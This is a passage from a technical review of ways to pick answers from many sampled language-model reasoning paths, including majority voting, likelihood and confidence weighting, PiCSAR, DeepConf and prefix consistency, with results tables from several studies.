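Researchers compare scores fairly by applying them to the same pool of paths. In 2022, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 paths per question from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and tried several ways of getting one answer from them. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four of their six benchmarks. AQuA and SVAMP contain maths word problems, and ARC-challenge contains school science questions.

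| Rule | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | ARC-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path by greedy decoding | 56.5 | 35.8 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 48.3 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Vote weighted by response probability | 74.1 | 48.0 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| Vote weighted by raw likelihood | 59.9 | 38.2 | 76.2 | 83.5 |
| Highest average response probability | 22.1 | 15.7 | 40.5 | 51.7 |

### Likelihood as a voting weight

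Weighting by response probability scored within 0.3 points of the plain vote on all six benchmarks. Weighting by raw likelihood, the exponential of the summed log-probability, did far worse. It beat greedy decoding by only 3.4 points on GSM8K and fell below it on four of the six benchmarks. With raw likelihood, a few short paths determine the result, as in the five-path example, so the method is close to best-of-N.

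Wang and colleagues thought weighting had no effect because the response probabilities of paths to the same question were very close together, as in the five-path example. In an April 2022 version of the paper, they had written that the plain vote worked "significantly better" than weighting by probability, and suggested poor calibration as the cause. The later table shows a large gap only for raw likelihood.

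The rule in the last row of the table ignores how often an answer appears. It scores each answer by the average response probability of its paths, so an answer that one path reached can beat an answer that thirty paths reached. Since the probabilities are nearly equal, tiny differences decide the winner, and rare answers win far too often. Kang and colleagues saw the same failure on MATH when they averaged self-certainty over the paths to each answer. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 paths to 32.9% with 64, because a larger sample contains more rare answers.

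### How many samples a weighted vote saves

Scores that lie close together can still rank paths usefully, and rescaling can widen the gaps between them. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 30 paths for each of about 17,000 questions. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple choice across many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks, such as counting objects). They repeatedly drew smaller sets from each pool of 30 paths and averaged the results.

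They then asked how many paths a plain vote needs to match a weighted vote over five or ten paths. The accuracy gains below are relative, so a 1.1% gain would take a model from 80.0% to 80.9%.

| Score used as weight | Plain-vote paths to match 5 weighted | Plain-vote paths to match 10 weighted | Saving at 10 | Accuracy gain at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Response probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% |
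| 0–100 rating | 6.4 | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Binary rating | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% |

P(True) and the binary rating share a prompt, but P(True) saved more than four times as many samples in percentage terms.

These savings depend on the tuned softmax temperature. Without rescaling, P(True) saved 32% at ten paths and response probability saved 24%. Someone with no labelled questions to tune on should expect savings closer to those figures.

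The savings look much larger than the accuracy gains because a majority vote improves slowly after about ten paths, so matching even a small gain can take many more samples. P(True) saved 53% of the samples on GSM8K while raising accuracy by only 0.6%, compared with 34% and 2.0% on MATH. A large saving can therefore mean that the voting curve is flat, and the accuracy gain is the more useful measure for someone who has already drawn the samples. In some cases, even 30 plain votes did not match the accuracy of ten weighted ones. The researchers counted these cases as needing 31 votes, so the average savings are somewhat too low.

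The advantage of P(True) over response probability also varied by benchmark. On Big-Bench-Hard, their savings were nearly equal, at 47% and 45%. On MATH, P(True) saved twice as much (34% against 17%).

Part of the benefit comes from breaking ties. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried using P(True) only when the plain vote was tied, and this raised accuracy by 0.7% at ten paths, compared with 1.1% for the full method. Ties may also explain why response probability helped here without rescaling when it had not helped PaLM. Even a tiny difference in weight can break a tie, and ties are more common with five or ten paths than with 40. The gain from unscaled response probability fell from 1.1% at five paths to 0.6% at ten and 0.3% at 30, which is consistent with this explanation. P(True) does more than break ties, since with a tuned temperature it still raised accuracy by 0.9% at 30 paths.

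### Keeping only the highest-scoring path

The same scores do much worse when used alone to choose a path. Picking the path with the highest P(True) gave a relative accuracy 1.9% below that of a plain vote with five paths, and 4.5% below with ten. Picking the best of ten by P(True) only matched a plain vote over about 5.4 paths. Doubling the candidates from five to ten was equivalent to adding less than one path to a plain vote.

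Ranking by likelihood has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues ranked paths from code-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, by log-probability and kept the top one. Accuracy rose as they sampled more paths, but much less than it did with a majority vote over the same number of paths.

They also tried beam search, which searches directly for likely text. It extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely, so a wider beam usually finds a likelier path. With UL2-20B, a smaller Google model, accuracy on AQuA dropped from 23.6% with a beam of one to 10.2% with a beam of 40. A vote over 40 sampled paths reached 26.9%. One would expect this pattern if the most likely texts were mostly wrong, as in the egg example, where sharpening lowered accuracy.

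Kang and colleagues designed self-certainty for best-of-N selection. They drew 64 paths per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, discarded those without a readable answer, and compared several scores on LiveBench-Math, a set of questions published after the model's release. Accuracy kept rising at 32 and 64 paths only when they selected by self-certainty. With perplexity, entropy and the other scores, it levelled off or declined after 16. Those scores also tended to favour longer responses, while self-certainty hardly varied with length.

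It still did worse than a plain vote. The next table gives accuracy in percent with 8 and 64 paths. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of a short Python program.

| Rule | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 64 | CRUXEval, 8 | CRUXEval, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path with an answer | 49.1 | 49.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Best path by self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
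| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Borda vote, $q = 1.2$ | 58.9 | 64.1 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 47.9 | 50.9 |

With eight times as many paths, self-certainty gained 2.1 points on MATH and voting gained 4.8, so voting's lead widened.

Combining self-certainty with voting, through the rank-based Borda vote, helped a little. Averaged over all benchmarks and both sample sizes, self-certainty alone scored 52.7%, the plain vote 56.2%, and the Borda vote 56.5% with the best of four exponents. The best exponent on MATH rose from 0.5 at 8 paths to 1.2 at 64. Too large an exponent removed the benefit. At $q = 2$ and 64 paths, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.0%, more than three points below the plain vote.

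A single run with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave the same order. On MATH problems of medium difficulty with 64 paths, self-certainty reached 84.1%, the vote 87.6% and the best Borda vote 88.1%.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so majority voting doesn't work for code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It also beat universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the responses and names the most consistent one. With the Llama model, universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.3% with 8 candidates to 85.7% with 64.

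Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty scales like a reward model but takes far less compute. Their experiments support the claim about compute. They don't support the comparison of accuracy, because they include no reward model.

### A joint likelihood that beat the vote

The results so far suggest that voting is hard to beat by picking a single path. The main exception is PiCSAR, which adds an answer term to the summed log-probability of the reasoning. In the version published in the Findings of ACL 2026, Leang and colleagues used it to pick single paths sampled from five ordinary language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem.

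In 20 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, PiCSAR with six paths matched or beat every baseline that used 16 or 32 paths. The baselines were greedy decoding, majority voting, the single path with the highest P(True), and a Borda vote on self-certainty. Universal self-consistency was tested only with six paths, because longer lists of solutions did not fit in the prompt.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 show which part of the score does the work:

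| Rule | 6 paths | 32 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Best path by P(True) | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| Borda vote on self-certainty | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| Best path by mean log-probability of the reasoning | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| Best path by summed log-probability of the reasoning | 53.1 | 51.5 |
| Best path by the answer term alone | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| PiCSAR | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| At least one correct path | 72.8 | 82.2 |

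With six paths, the summed log-probability of the reasoning accounts for nearly all of PiCSAR's success, and the answer term adds 0.2 points. The answer term matters more with 32 paths, where the reasoning term alone has begun to lose accuracy, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong path with a very high likelihood. Adding the answer term makes up the loss.

On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, choosing among Llama-3.1-8B's paths by mean log-probability scored 22.1% with six paths and 18.4% with 32. Choosing by summed log-probability scored 29.1% with six paths and 32.5% with 32. Dividing by length made likelihood a worse guide, at least for this model.

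The margins were smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, solved 73.0% of MATH-500 by majority vote over six paths, 73.4% by greedy decoding and 73.7% with PiCSAR.

Leang and colleagues also ran two trained reward models on paths from four generators. On MATH-500, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.0%, the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit averaged 65.7%, and PiCSAR averaged 64.5% without training. On GSM8K, Skywork averaged 90.5%, LMUnit 91.6% and PiCSAR 90.9%. PiCSAR came close to the reward models, but all three failed to select a correct path on many questions that had one. On Llama-3.1-70B's MATH-500 paths, they scored between 62.6% and 64.0%, although at least one of the six paths was correct on 77.1% of the questions.

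The tests on reasoning models used six paths, and PiCSAR beat the majority vote in 19 of 21 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 61.1% with PiCSAR and 47.8% with the majority vote, a difference of four problems out of 30, averaged over three runs.

### Why likelihood lost in 2022 and won later

Raw likelihood scored 14.5 points below voting on GSM8K in the PaLM test, while summed log-probability scored 6.7 points above voting on MATH-500 in the PiCSAR test. The results differ mainly because voting beat greedy decoding by 17.9 points with PaLM but scored below it with Llama-3.1-8B. Likelihood beat greedy decoding by similar margins in both tests, 3.4 points with PaLM and two to three points with Llama.

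The weak vote is hard to attribute to the model, because Kang and colleagues used the same Llama model on the full MATH test set and a vote over eight paths raised accuracy from 48.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6%. PiCSAR's 53.3% on the 500-question subset is lower, although differences in prompts and questions make the comparison rough.

Sampling settings explain some of the difference. Both groups used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. Leang and colleagues set that total at 0.6, and Kang and colleagues at 0.9. A lower total makes paths more alike, so more of them share mistakes and voting corrects fewer errors. Picking the most likely path does not rely on variety in the same way.

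Narrow sampling probably does not fully explain the Llama vote's low score, because the vote did worse than a typical single path. When Leang and colleagues ranked the six paths by PiCSAR score, the top path was correct on 53.3% of the questions, the third on 48.8% and the last on 44.2%. The vote over all six scored 46.3%. A vote can do worse than a typical path when many questions have a popular wrong answer, when the program counts different spellings of one answer as different votes, or when it counts unfinished paths as votes for the same answer. Kang and colleagues avoided the last problem by removing paths without an answer.

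The results for weighted voting are another reason for doubt, because they suggest that the plain vote in Leang and colleagues' test was unusually poor. They report that a vote weighted by P(True) solved 54.9% of MATH-500 with six of Llama-3.1-8B's paths, 8.6 points more than the plain vote and slightly more than PiCSAR. With 32 paths it solved 58.2%, against PiCSAR's 53.9%. In the much larger study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the same weighting improved MATH accuracy by only 2 to 3% in relative terms, a gain several times smaller.

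A vote weighted by PiCSAR's own score did better still, at 62.5% with six paths, but the table of weighted-vote results contains errors. Some accuracies exceed the share of questions with at least one correct path, which is impossible for any selection rule, and the weighted-vote rows for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are identical. The Llama figures on MATH-500 have neither problem, but the errors elsewhere in the table make them hard to rely on.

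Length probably matters too. Summed log-probability favours short paths, which hurts when a short path has skipped a necessary step but helps when a long path keeps repeating the same steps. PaLM imitated eight short worked examples, with no instruction to spell out every step. PiCSAR prompted models to break their reasoning into the smallest possible steps, which makes skipping less likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paths that PiCSAR ranked first averaged 16 sentences, and those it ranked last averaged 65. In many of the long paths, the model probably kept revising its work without settling on an answer.

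Together, these differences make PiCSAR's lead over voting weak evidence that likelihood is the better rule in general. The result does show that summed log-probability can beat greedy decoding and other ways of picking a single path, at least when the prompt discourages shortcuts and wrong paths tend to be long-winded.

### Scoring paths with a second model

The model that scores a path can be different from the one that wrote it. Leang and colleagues had smaller models compute PiCSAR's answer term for paths from Llama-3.1-70B, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the answer term measures something that isn't specific to one model. However, the reasoning term still came from the generator and often decides the ranking by itself, so changing the model that computes the answer term could have had little effect regardless of what that term measures.

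*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reverses the direction of the likelihood by training a second model to write the reasoning when given both the question and the answer. To score a finished path, this inverse model takes the question and the proposed answer and computes the mean log-probability of the reasoning between them. The score measures how natural the reasoning looks as a route to that answer.

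Bayes' rule relates this quantity to PiCSAR's. For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $y$,

$$\log p(r \mid x, y) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first two terms on the right are the joint log-likelihood. The third subtracts the log of the answer's total probability, which the answer's share of the votes estimates. If one answer gets 60% of the paths and another gets 40%, subtracting the logs adds 0.51 to the score of every path to the first answer and 0.92 to every path to the second. An inverse model that matched the generator's probabilities exactly would therefore favour rare answers, the opposite of what a vote does.

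So the inverse likelihood needs something extra to pick out correct paths, and Korman adds it in training. The inverse model learns to reproduce reasoning from correct paths, and a second term in the loss pushes correct and incorrect paths apart. If $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that it gives to correct and incorrect paths for one question, the extra term is

$$\max\big(m - (\ell_+ - \ell_-),\, 0\big)$$

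A penalty term applies during training until correct paths score higher than incorrect ones by at least the margin $m$. Without this term, the model tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning contains far more tokens. With it, the method resembles a trained verifier more than the other likelihood scores in this comparison do. The method needs questions with known answers for training, but not to score new paths.

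Korman tested the idea with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model already trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Selection accuracy rose from 75.3% with majority voting to 96.9% with the inverse model. The generator solved about 91% of Countdown problems within 32 attempts, so the 96.9% probably covers only problems where at least one sampled path was correct.

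Countdown suits this method unusually well because its answer is a whole expression, which reveals most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Korman gives this as a main reason why the inverse model was much better at writing useful reasoning for Countdown than for GSM8K. Countdown may also put voting at a disadvantage, since several different expressions can be correct and split the vote. Checking a Countdown answer doesn't require a language model, because a program can evaluate the expression.

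A second model can also learn a reward directly instead of supplying a likelihood. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) criticize ordinary training on expert solutions because it teaches a model to imitate the expert, by raising the average log-probability of the expert's tokens, but gives it no explicit way to compare alternative steps.

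Their alternative is a classifier that reads a path token by token and estimates the probability $D$ that the reasoning so far belongs with the good examples. Each scored token gets the reward

$$\log D - \log(1 - D)$$

and the path's score is an average over tokens. This has the same form as the difference between log p(yes) and log p(no) in a self-evaluation prompt, but it comes from a classifier trained for the purpose.

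Fanconi and colleagues count the model's own paths as good examples when their answer matches the expert's, and add expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. They do this because if all the good examples were expert solutions and all the bad ones came from the model, the classifier could succeed by recognising the expert's style. A path that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still counts as good.

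In tests on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the medical question set MedReason, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the best of 16 paths by the learned reward improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a single attempt. PaLM's majority vote gained 17.9 points over a single greedy path on GSM8K without a trained scorer, so a learned reward has to beat a vote over the same 16 paths to justify its extra training.

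## Voting tests on long reasoning

Most of the solutions in those tests were short. Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf, their set of confidence scores for parts of a path, on reasoning models that can write 20,000 tokens before they answer. They also used far larger samples than the studies above.

### DeepConf against a plain vote

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 complete paths for every problem. For each test, they drew 512 of these paths and held a vote, repeated this 64 times, and averaged the results. They used five open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME, HMMT, GPQA Diamond and BRUMO, a mathematics olympiad at Brown University.

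The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The last two columns show the results of filtering the paths by tail confidence, which covers the final 2,048 tokens, and then holding a weighted vote among the rest.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted by average confidence | Top 90% by tail confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
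| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 23 combinations, probably because the averages for one problem are too close together to overturn a lead. A filter changes the vote much more, since it gives nine in ten paths a weight of zero.

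Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence beat the plain vote in 16 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. Average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.5%. Most of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek-8B, which is Qwen3-8B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The average gain over the other 18 combinations was about 0.4 points.

GPT-OSS-120B's 99.9% on AIME 2025 is the best known of these figures. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the rise from 97.0% is less than one problem. HMMT also has 30 problems, and the loss there is slightly more than one problem. The 64 repetitions make the averages precise for these problems and stored paths, but they don't measure how the filter would do on other problems.

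Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident in a wrong answer. Filtering then removes the less confident paths that would have outvoted that answer. The best share of paths to keep also varies. With lowest group confidence as the score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 82.6% with a plain vote to 79.5% with the top half of the paths and 77.9% with the top tenth. Qwen3-32B on HMMT did best with the top quarter, at 67.3%, against 63.4% with a plain vote and 64.4% with the top tenth. Someone without labelled problems can't tell which share is best. Keeping the top 90% is safer, but with tail confidence it raised the overall average by only 0.3 points.

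### Which part of the path to score

Accuracy depends somewhat on which part of the path is used to measure confidence. Keeping the tenth of paths with the highest confidence in their first 10% gave an average of 81.9%, below the plain vote. In this early part, the model mostly restates the problem and tries out plans. Filtering by confidence over the whole path gave 83.9%, while tail confidence and lowest group confidence gave 84.5% and 84.4%. These two local scores therefore beat the whole-path average by about half a point, although the gap can be much larger in single cases. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, the whole-path filter scored 80.3%, 8.6 points below the tail filter.

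Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, replaced these fixed averages with a small neural network. It uses the last 2,048 confidence values of a path, in order, to estimate the probability that the answer is right, without using the question or the path's text. They trained it on 600 questions from each of three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 128 paths per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

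On new questions, the network separated correct from incorrect paths better than tail confidence did. When Liu and colleagues gave it only 64 consecutive values at a time, the windows nearest the end of the path were generally the most informative, which supports measuring confidence at the tail. Their measure of separation seems to compare paths across questions as well as within each question, so some of the network's success may come from recognising hard questions. Unlike DeepConf's scores, the network also needs known answers for training.

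### Stopping weak paths early

Filtering finished paths saves no computation, because the model has already generated them all. If the filter uses lowest group confidence, the program can instead stop a path as soon as one window falls below the filter's cutoff. That path would have failed the filter anyway, because its lowest value can't rise as the path continues.

The threshold is set so that about a tenth of the 16 initial paths reach it in the strict version, DeepConf-low, and about nine tenths in the lenient version, DeepConf-high. A second rule stops sampling altogether when one answer holds at least 95% of the weighted vote.

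Across all 23 combinations, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 paths, and the lenient version used 17% to 59% fewer. Two rules produce these savings, and only one of them stops unconfident paths. The next table shows each rule's effect separately for the strict version, with tokens in millions for the whole benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote, tokens | Confidence rule only, tokens | Both rules, tokens | Plain vote, accuracy | Both rules, accuracy |
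|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 355 | 151 | 78 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 449 | 191 | 160 | 69.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 277 | 178 | 131 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 | 140 | 66 | 84.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 276 | 190 | 155 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the confidence rule, which stops unconfident paths, saves 60 million tokens, and the consensus rule saves another 74 million. In the lenient version, the confidence rule reduces the total only from 200 million to 194 million, and the consensus rule then reduces it to 88 million. A plain vote could also stop once its result was clear, so a comparison with a vote that always runs to 512 paths overstates how much confidence contributes to the savings.

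The savings also depend on the budget. The first 16 paths always run to the end, so a budget of 32 paths leaves little to cut. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, adding the consensus rule to the strict version saved 53% of the tokens at a budget of 512 paths and 15% at a budget of 32.

### Ranking long paths to the same question

Voting results depend on both the quality of a score and the rule that uses it. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured the scores directly in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They sampled 128 paths per problem from each of four reasoning models and 64 per problem from a fifth, Ministral3-14B. Their benchmarks were AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025, the February 2026 HMMT and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

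For each problem with both correct and incorrect paths, they computed the AUROC among that problem's paths, then averaged over problems. The table shows two of the four benchmarks. Self-certainty here uses the 20 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, so it is the same as DeepConf's average confidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Self-certainty | DeepConf tail | 0–100 rating | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
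| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.516 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 0.641 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.551 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | FrontierScience | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.587 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 0.560 | 0.645 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Nemotron3-30B | FrontierScience | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.524 | 0.493 |
| Nemotron3-30B | AIME 2025 | 0.520 | 0.465 | 0.606 | 0.578 |
| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.571 | 0.620 |
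| Nemotron2-9B | AIME 2025 | 0.537 | 0.665 | 0.584 | 0.724 |
| Ministral3-14B | FrontierScience | 0.318 | 0.349 | 0.505 | 0.469 |
| Ministral3-14B | AIME 2025 | 0.408 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.441 |

Most values are close to 0.5 on FrontierScience, where a single path is right between 9% and 34% of the time. The scores help least on problems like these, where a vote is most likely to fail.

Neither family of scores is best for every model. Of the four scores, DeepConf's tail score was the best for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, HMMT (0.728) and BRUMO (0.606). P(True) was the best for Nemotron2-9B on all four benchmarks, reaching 0.708 on BRUMO. A score's success with one model is therefore a poor guide to whether to use it with another.

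Ministral3-14B tends to be more confident in incorrect paths than in correct ones. Self-certainty, the tail score and P(True) all have AUROCs below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. On FrontierScience, an incorrect path has higher self-certainty than a correct one in about 68% of pairs, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.682, higher than any other value in the FrontierScience rows. The score therefore contains information about correctness, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled problems. The cause is unclear, though one possibility is repetitive text, which raises average confidence.

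Iwase and colleagues asked for ratings with the same wording as Taubenfeld and colleagues. An ordinary model responds to this wording by giving its rating at once. Reasoning models often wrote more text first, and the program failed to find a 0–100 rating for 27% of the paths and a binary rating for 13%. P(True) almost always returned a value.

### Confidence votes on a fixed token budget

Iwase and colleagues then gave every voting rule the same number of generated tokens per problem. They report voting results but no AUROC for response probability. The table shows percent accuracy on one benchmark for each model at 250,000 tokens per problem.

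| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Response probability | Self-certainty | DeepConf tail | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2026 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B, BRUMO 2025 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 88.6 |
| Nemotron2-9B, BRUMO 2025 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Ministral3-14B, BRUMO 2025 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 63.2 |

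Response probability did about as well as self-certainty in every row. It beat the plain vote by 2.2 points for Nemotron3-30B and otherwise stayed within 0.6 points of it. Resampling alone gives each figure a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.4 points. P(True) had the largest loss in the table, but also the largest gain for two models.

These votes used the raw scores as weights. Iwase and colleagues didn't tune a softmax temperature because they wanted to avoid fitting their own benchmarks, but tuning had made P(True) considerably more useful on short solutions. The table may therefore understate what confidence weighting can do, though this doesn't affect the AUROC values.

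### The top-10% filter with fewer samples

The same experiments tested DeepConf's strictest filter, which keeps the top 10% of paths by tail confidence, on much smaller budgets. At 250,000 tokens per problem, it scored below the plain vote in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The next table shows five of these combinations as the budget grows.

| Model and benchmark | Rule | 250,000 tokens | 1 million | 5 million |
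|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | Plain vote | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| | Top 10% | 88.4 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2026 | Plain vote | 70.8 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| | Top 10% | 68.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2026 | Plain vote | 73.6 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| | Top 10% | 66.7 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Nemotron2-9B, HMMT 2026 | Plain vote | 46.1 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| | Top 10% | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
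| Ministral3-14B, BRUMO 2025 | Plain vote | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| | Top 10% | 30.3 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

With a small sample, the filter is close to best-of-N. If each path takes 10,000 tokens, a budget of 250,000 tokens allows 25 paths, and the filter leaves two or three of them to vote. With 512 paths it leaves about 51, enough for a vote to correct some of the score's mistakes. For the two GPT-OSS models in the table, the filter does worse than the plain vote at first and catches up as the budget grows, but it overtakes the plain vote only on AIME. Nemotron2-9B gains almost eight points on HMMT at the largest budget.

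Drawing more samples doesn't fix a score that tends to rank wrong paths above correct ones. A single random path from Ministral3-14B is right on 42.1% of the BRUMO problems, and the filter does worse than that even with 5 million tokens.

The later tests differ from the original ones in more than sample size. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting, and a single path was right 91.8% of the time on AIME 2025, compared with 78.9% for Iwase and colleagues. The later tests also drew repeatedly from at most 128 stored paths, so larger budgets eventually repeat paths and can't reproduce a vote over 512 different ones. The budget still has an effect within the later data, where the model and its stored paths stay the same.

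### Regenerating the end of a path

Iwase and colleagues propose a rival score called prefix consistency. They cut each path after 75% of its tokens, have the model regenerate the rest, and check whether it reaches the same answer. The score uses neither token probabilities nor self-evaluation. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, correct answers recurred 66.0% of the time and incorrect ones 22.3% of the time. Correct answers recurred more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the gap was only 7.4 points for Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience.

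An answer that appears in both endings gets full weight. If the endings disagree, each answer gets a smaller weight, which is one eighth in the version that performs best on the hardest problems. A regenerated answer can therefore receive votes even if no original path reached it.

Iwase and colleagues prove when this vote succeeds with an unlimited number of paths, in the simple case of a question with two possible answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of first answers that are correct, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which correct and incorrect answers come back. When the endings disagree, both answers gain the same weight and nothing changes. Only pairs that agree affect the result, so the correct answer wins when

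$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

A plain vote needs $\pi$ to be above one half. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the threshold falls to 25%.

That example is too favourable in two respects. It has only two answers, so a wrong path that changes its answer must switch to the right one, while on a real question it can switch to another wrong answer. Iwase and colleagues found that regenerated answers were right about as often as the original ones, so the practical gain comes from the extra weight on repeated answers. Second, the rate $r_C$ falls as problems get harder, while $r_W$ changes much less, so the average rates overstate the advantage on problems that a plain vote gets wrong.

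As a ranking score, prefix consistency still had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B on AIME and HMMT, where DeepConf's tail score was highest, and Nemotron2-9B on every benchmark except HMMT, where P(True) was highest. Prefix consistency also worked for Ministral3-14B, with AUROCs from 0.652 to 0.759. On three of the benchmarks, the models had graded their own answers against the answer key, so Iwase and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers of four of the five models. Prefix consistency was ahead or behind in the same combinations after regrading.

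Rewriting the last quarter of each path raises the number of tokens per path to about 1.25 times the original, or about 1.5 to 1.6 times for Ministral3-14B. The method still needed fewer tokens than a plain vote to get 99% of the way from single-path accuracy to the plain vote's plateau. The median reduction was 4.6-fold, and the largest was 21-fold.

A flat voting curve inflates these ratios, as it does the savings on short solutions. On FrontierScience, GPT-OSS-120B's plain vote needs 107,000 tokens per problem to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99%. Prefix consistency needs about half as many tokens for the first target and a twentieth as many for the second, but with a million tokens each, the two methods score 50.8% and 49.5%. The difference is larger for Ministral3-14B on AIME, where a version of prefix consistency that gives unrepeated answers a quarter of the weight scores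 59.5% with a million tokens, against 53.5% for the plain vote.

When a plain vote already does well, a stopping rule can save more tokens than prefix consistency. Adaptive Consistency stops a plain vote once the leading answer is statistically unlikely to be overtaken. For Nemotron3-30B on AIME, it reached the 99% target with about a fifth of the tokens a plain vote needed, while prefix consistency needed more tokens than the plain vote. Prefix consistency also requires a model whose reasoning the user can cut and continue, which rules out many commercial models that hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

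## Tests of self-grading with written checks

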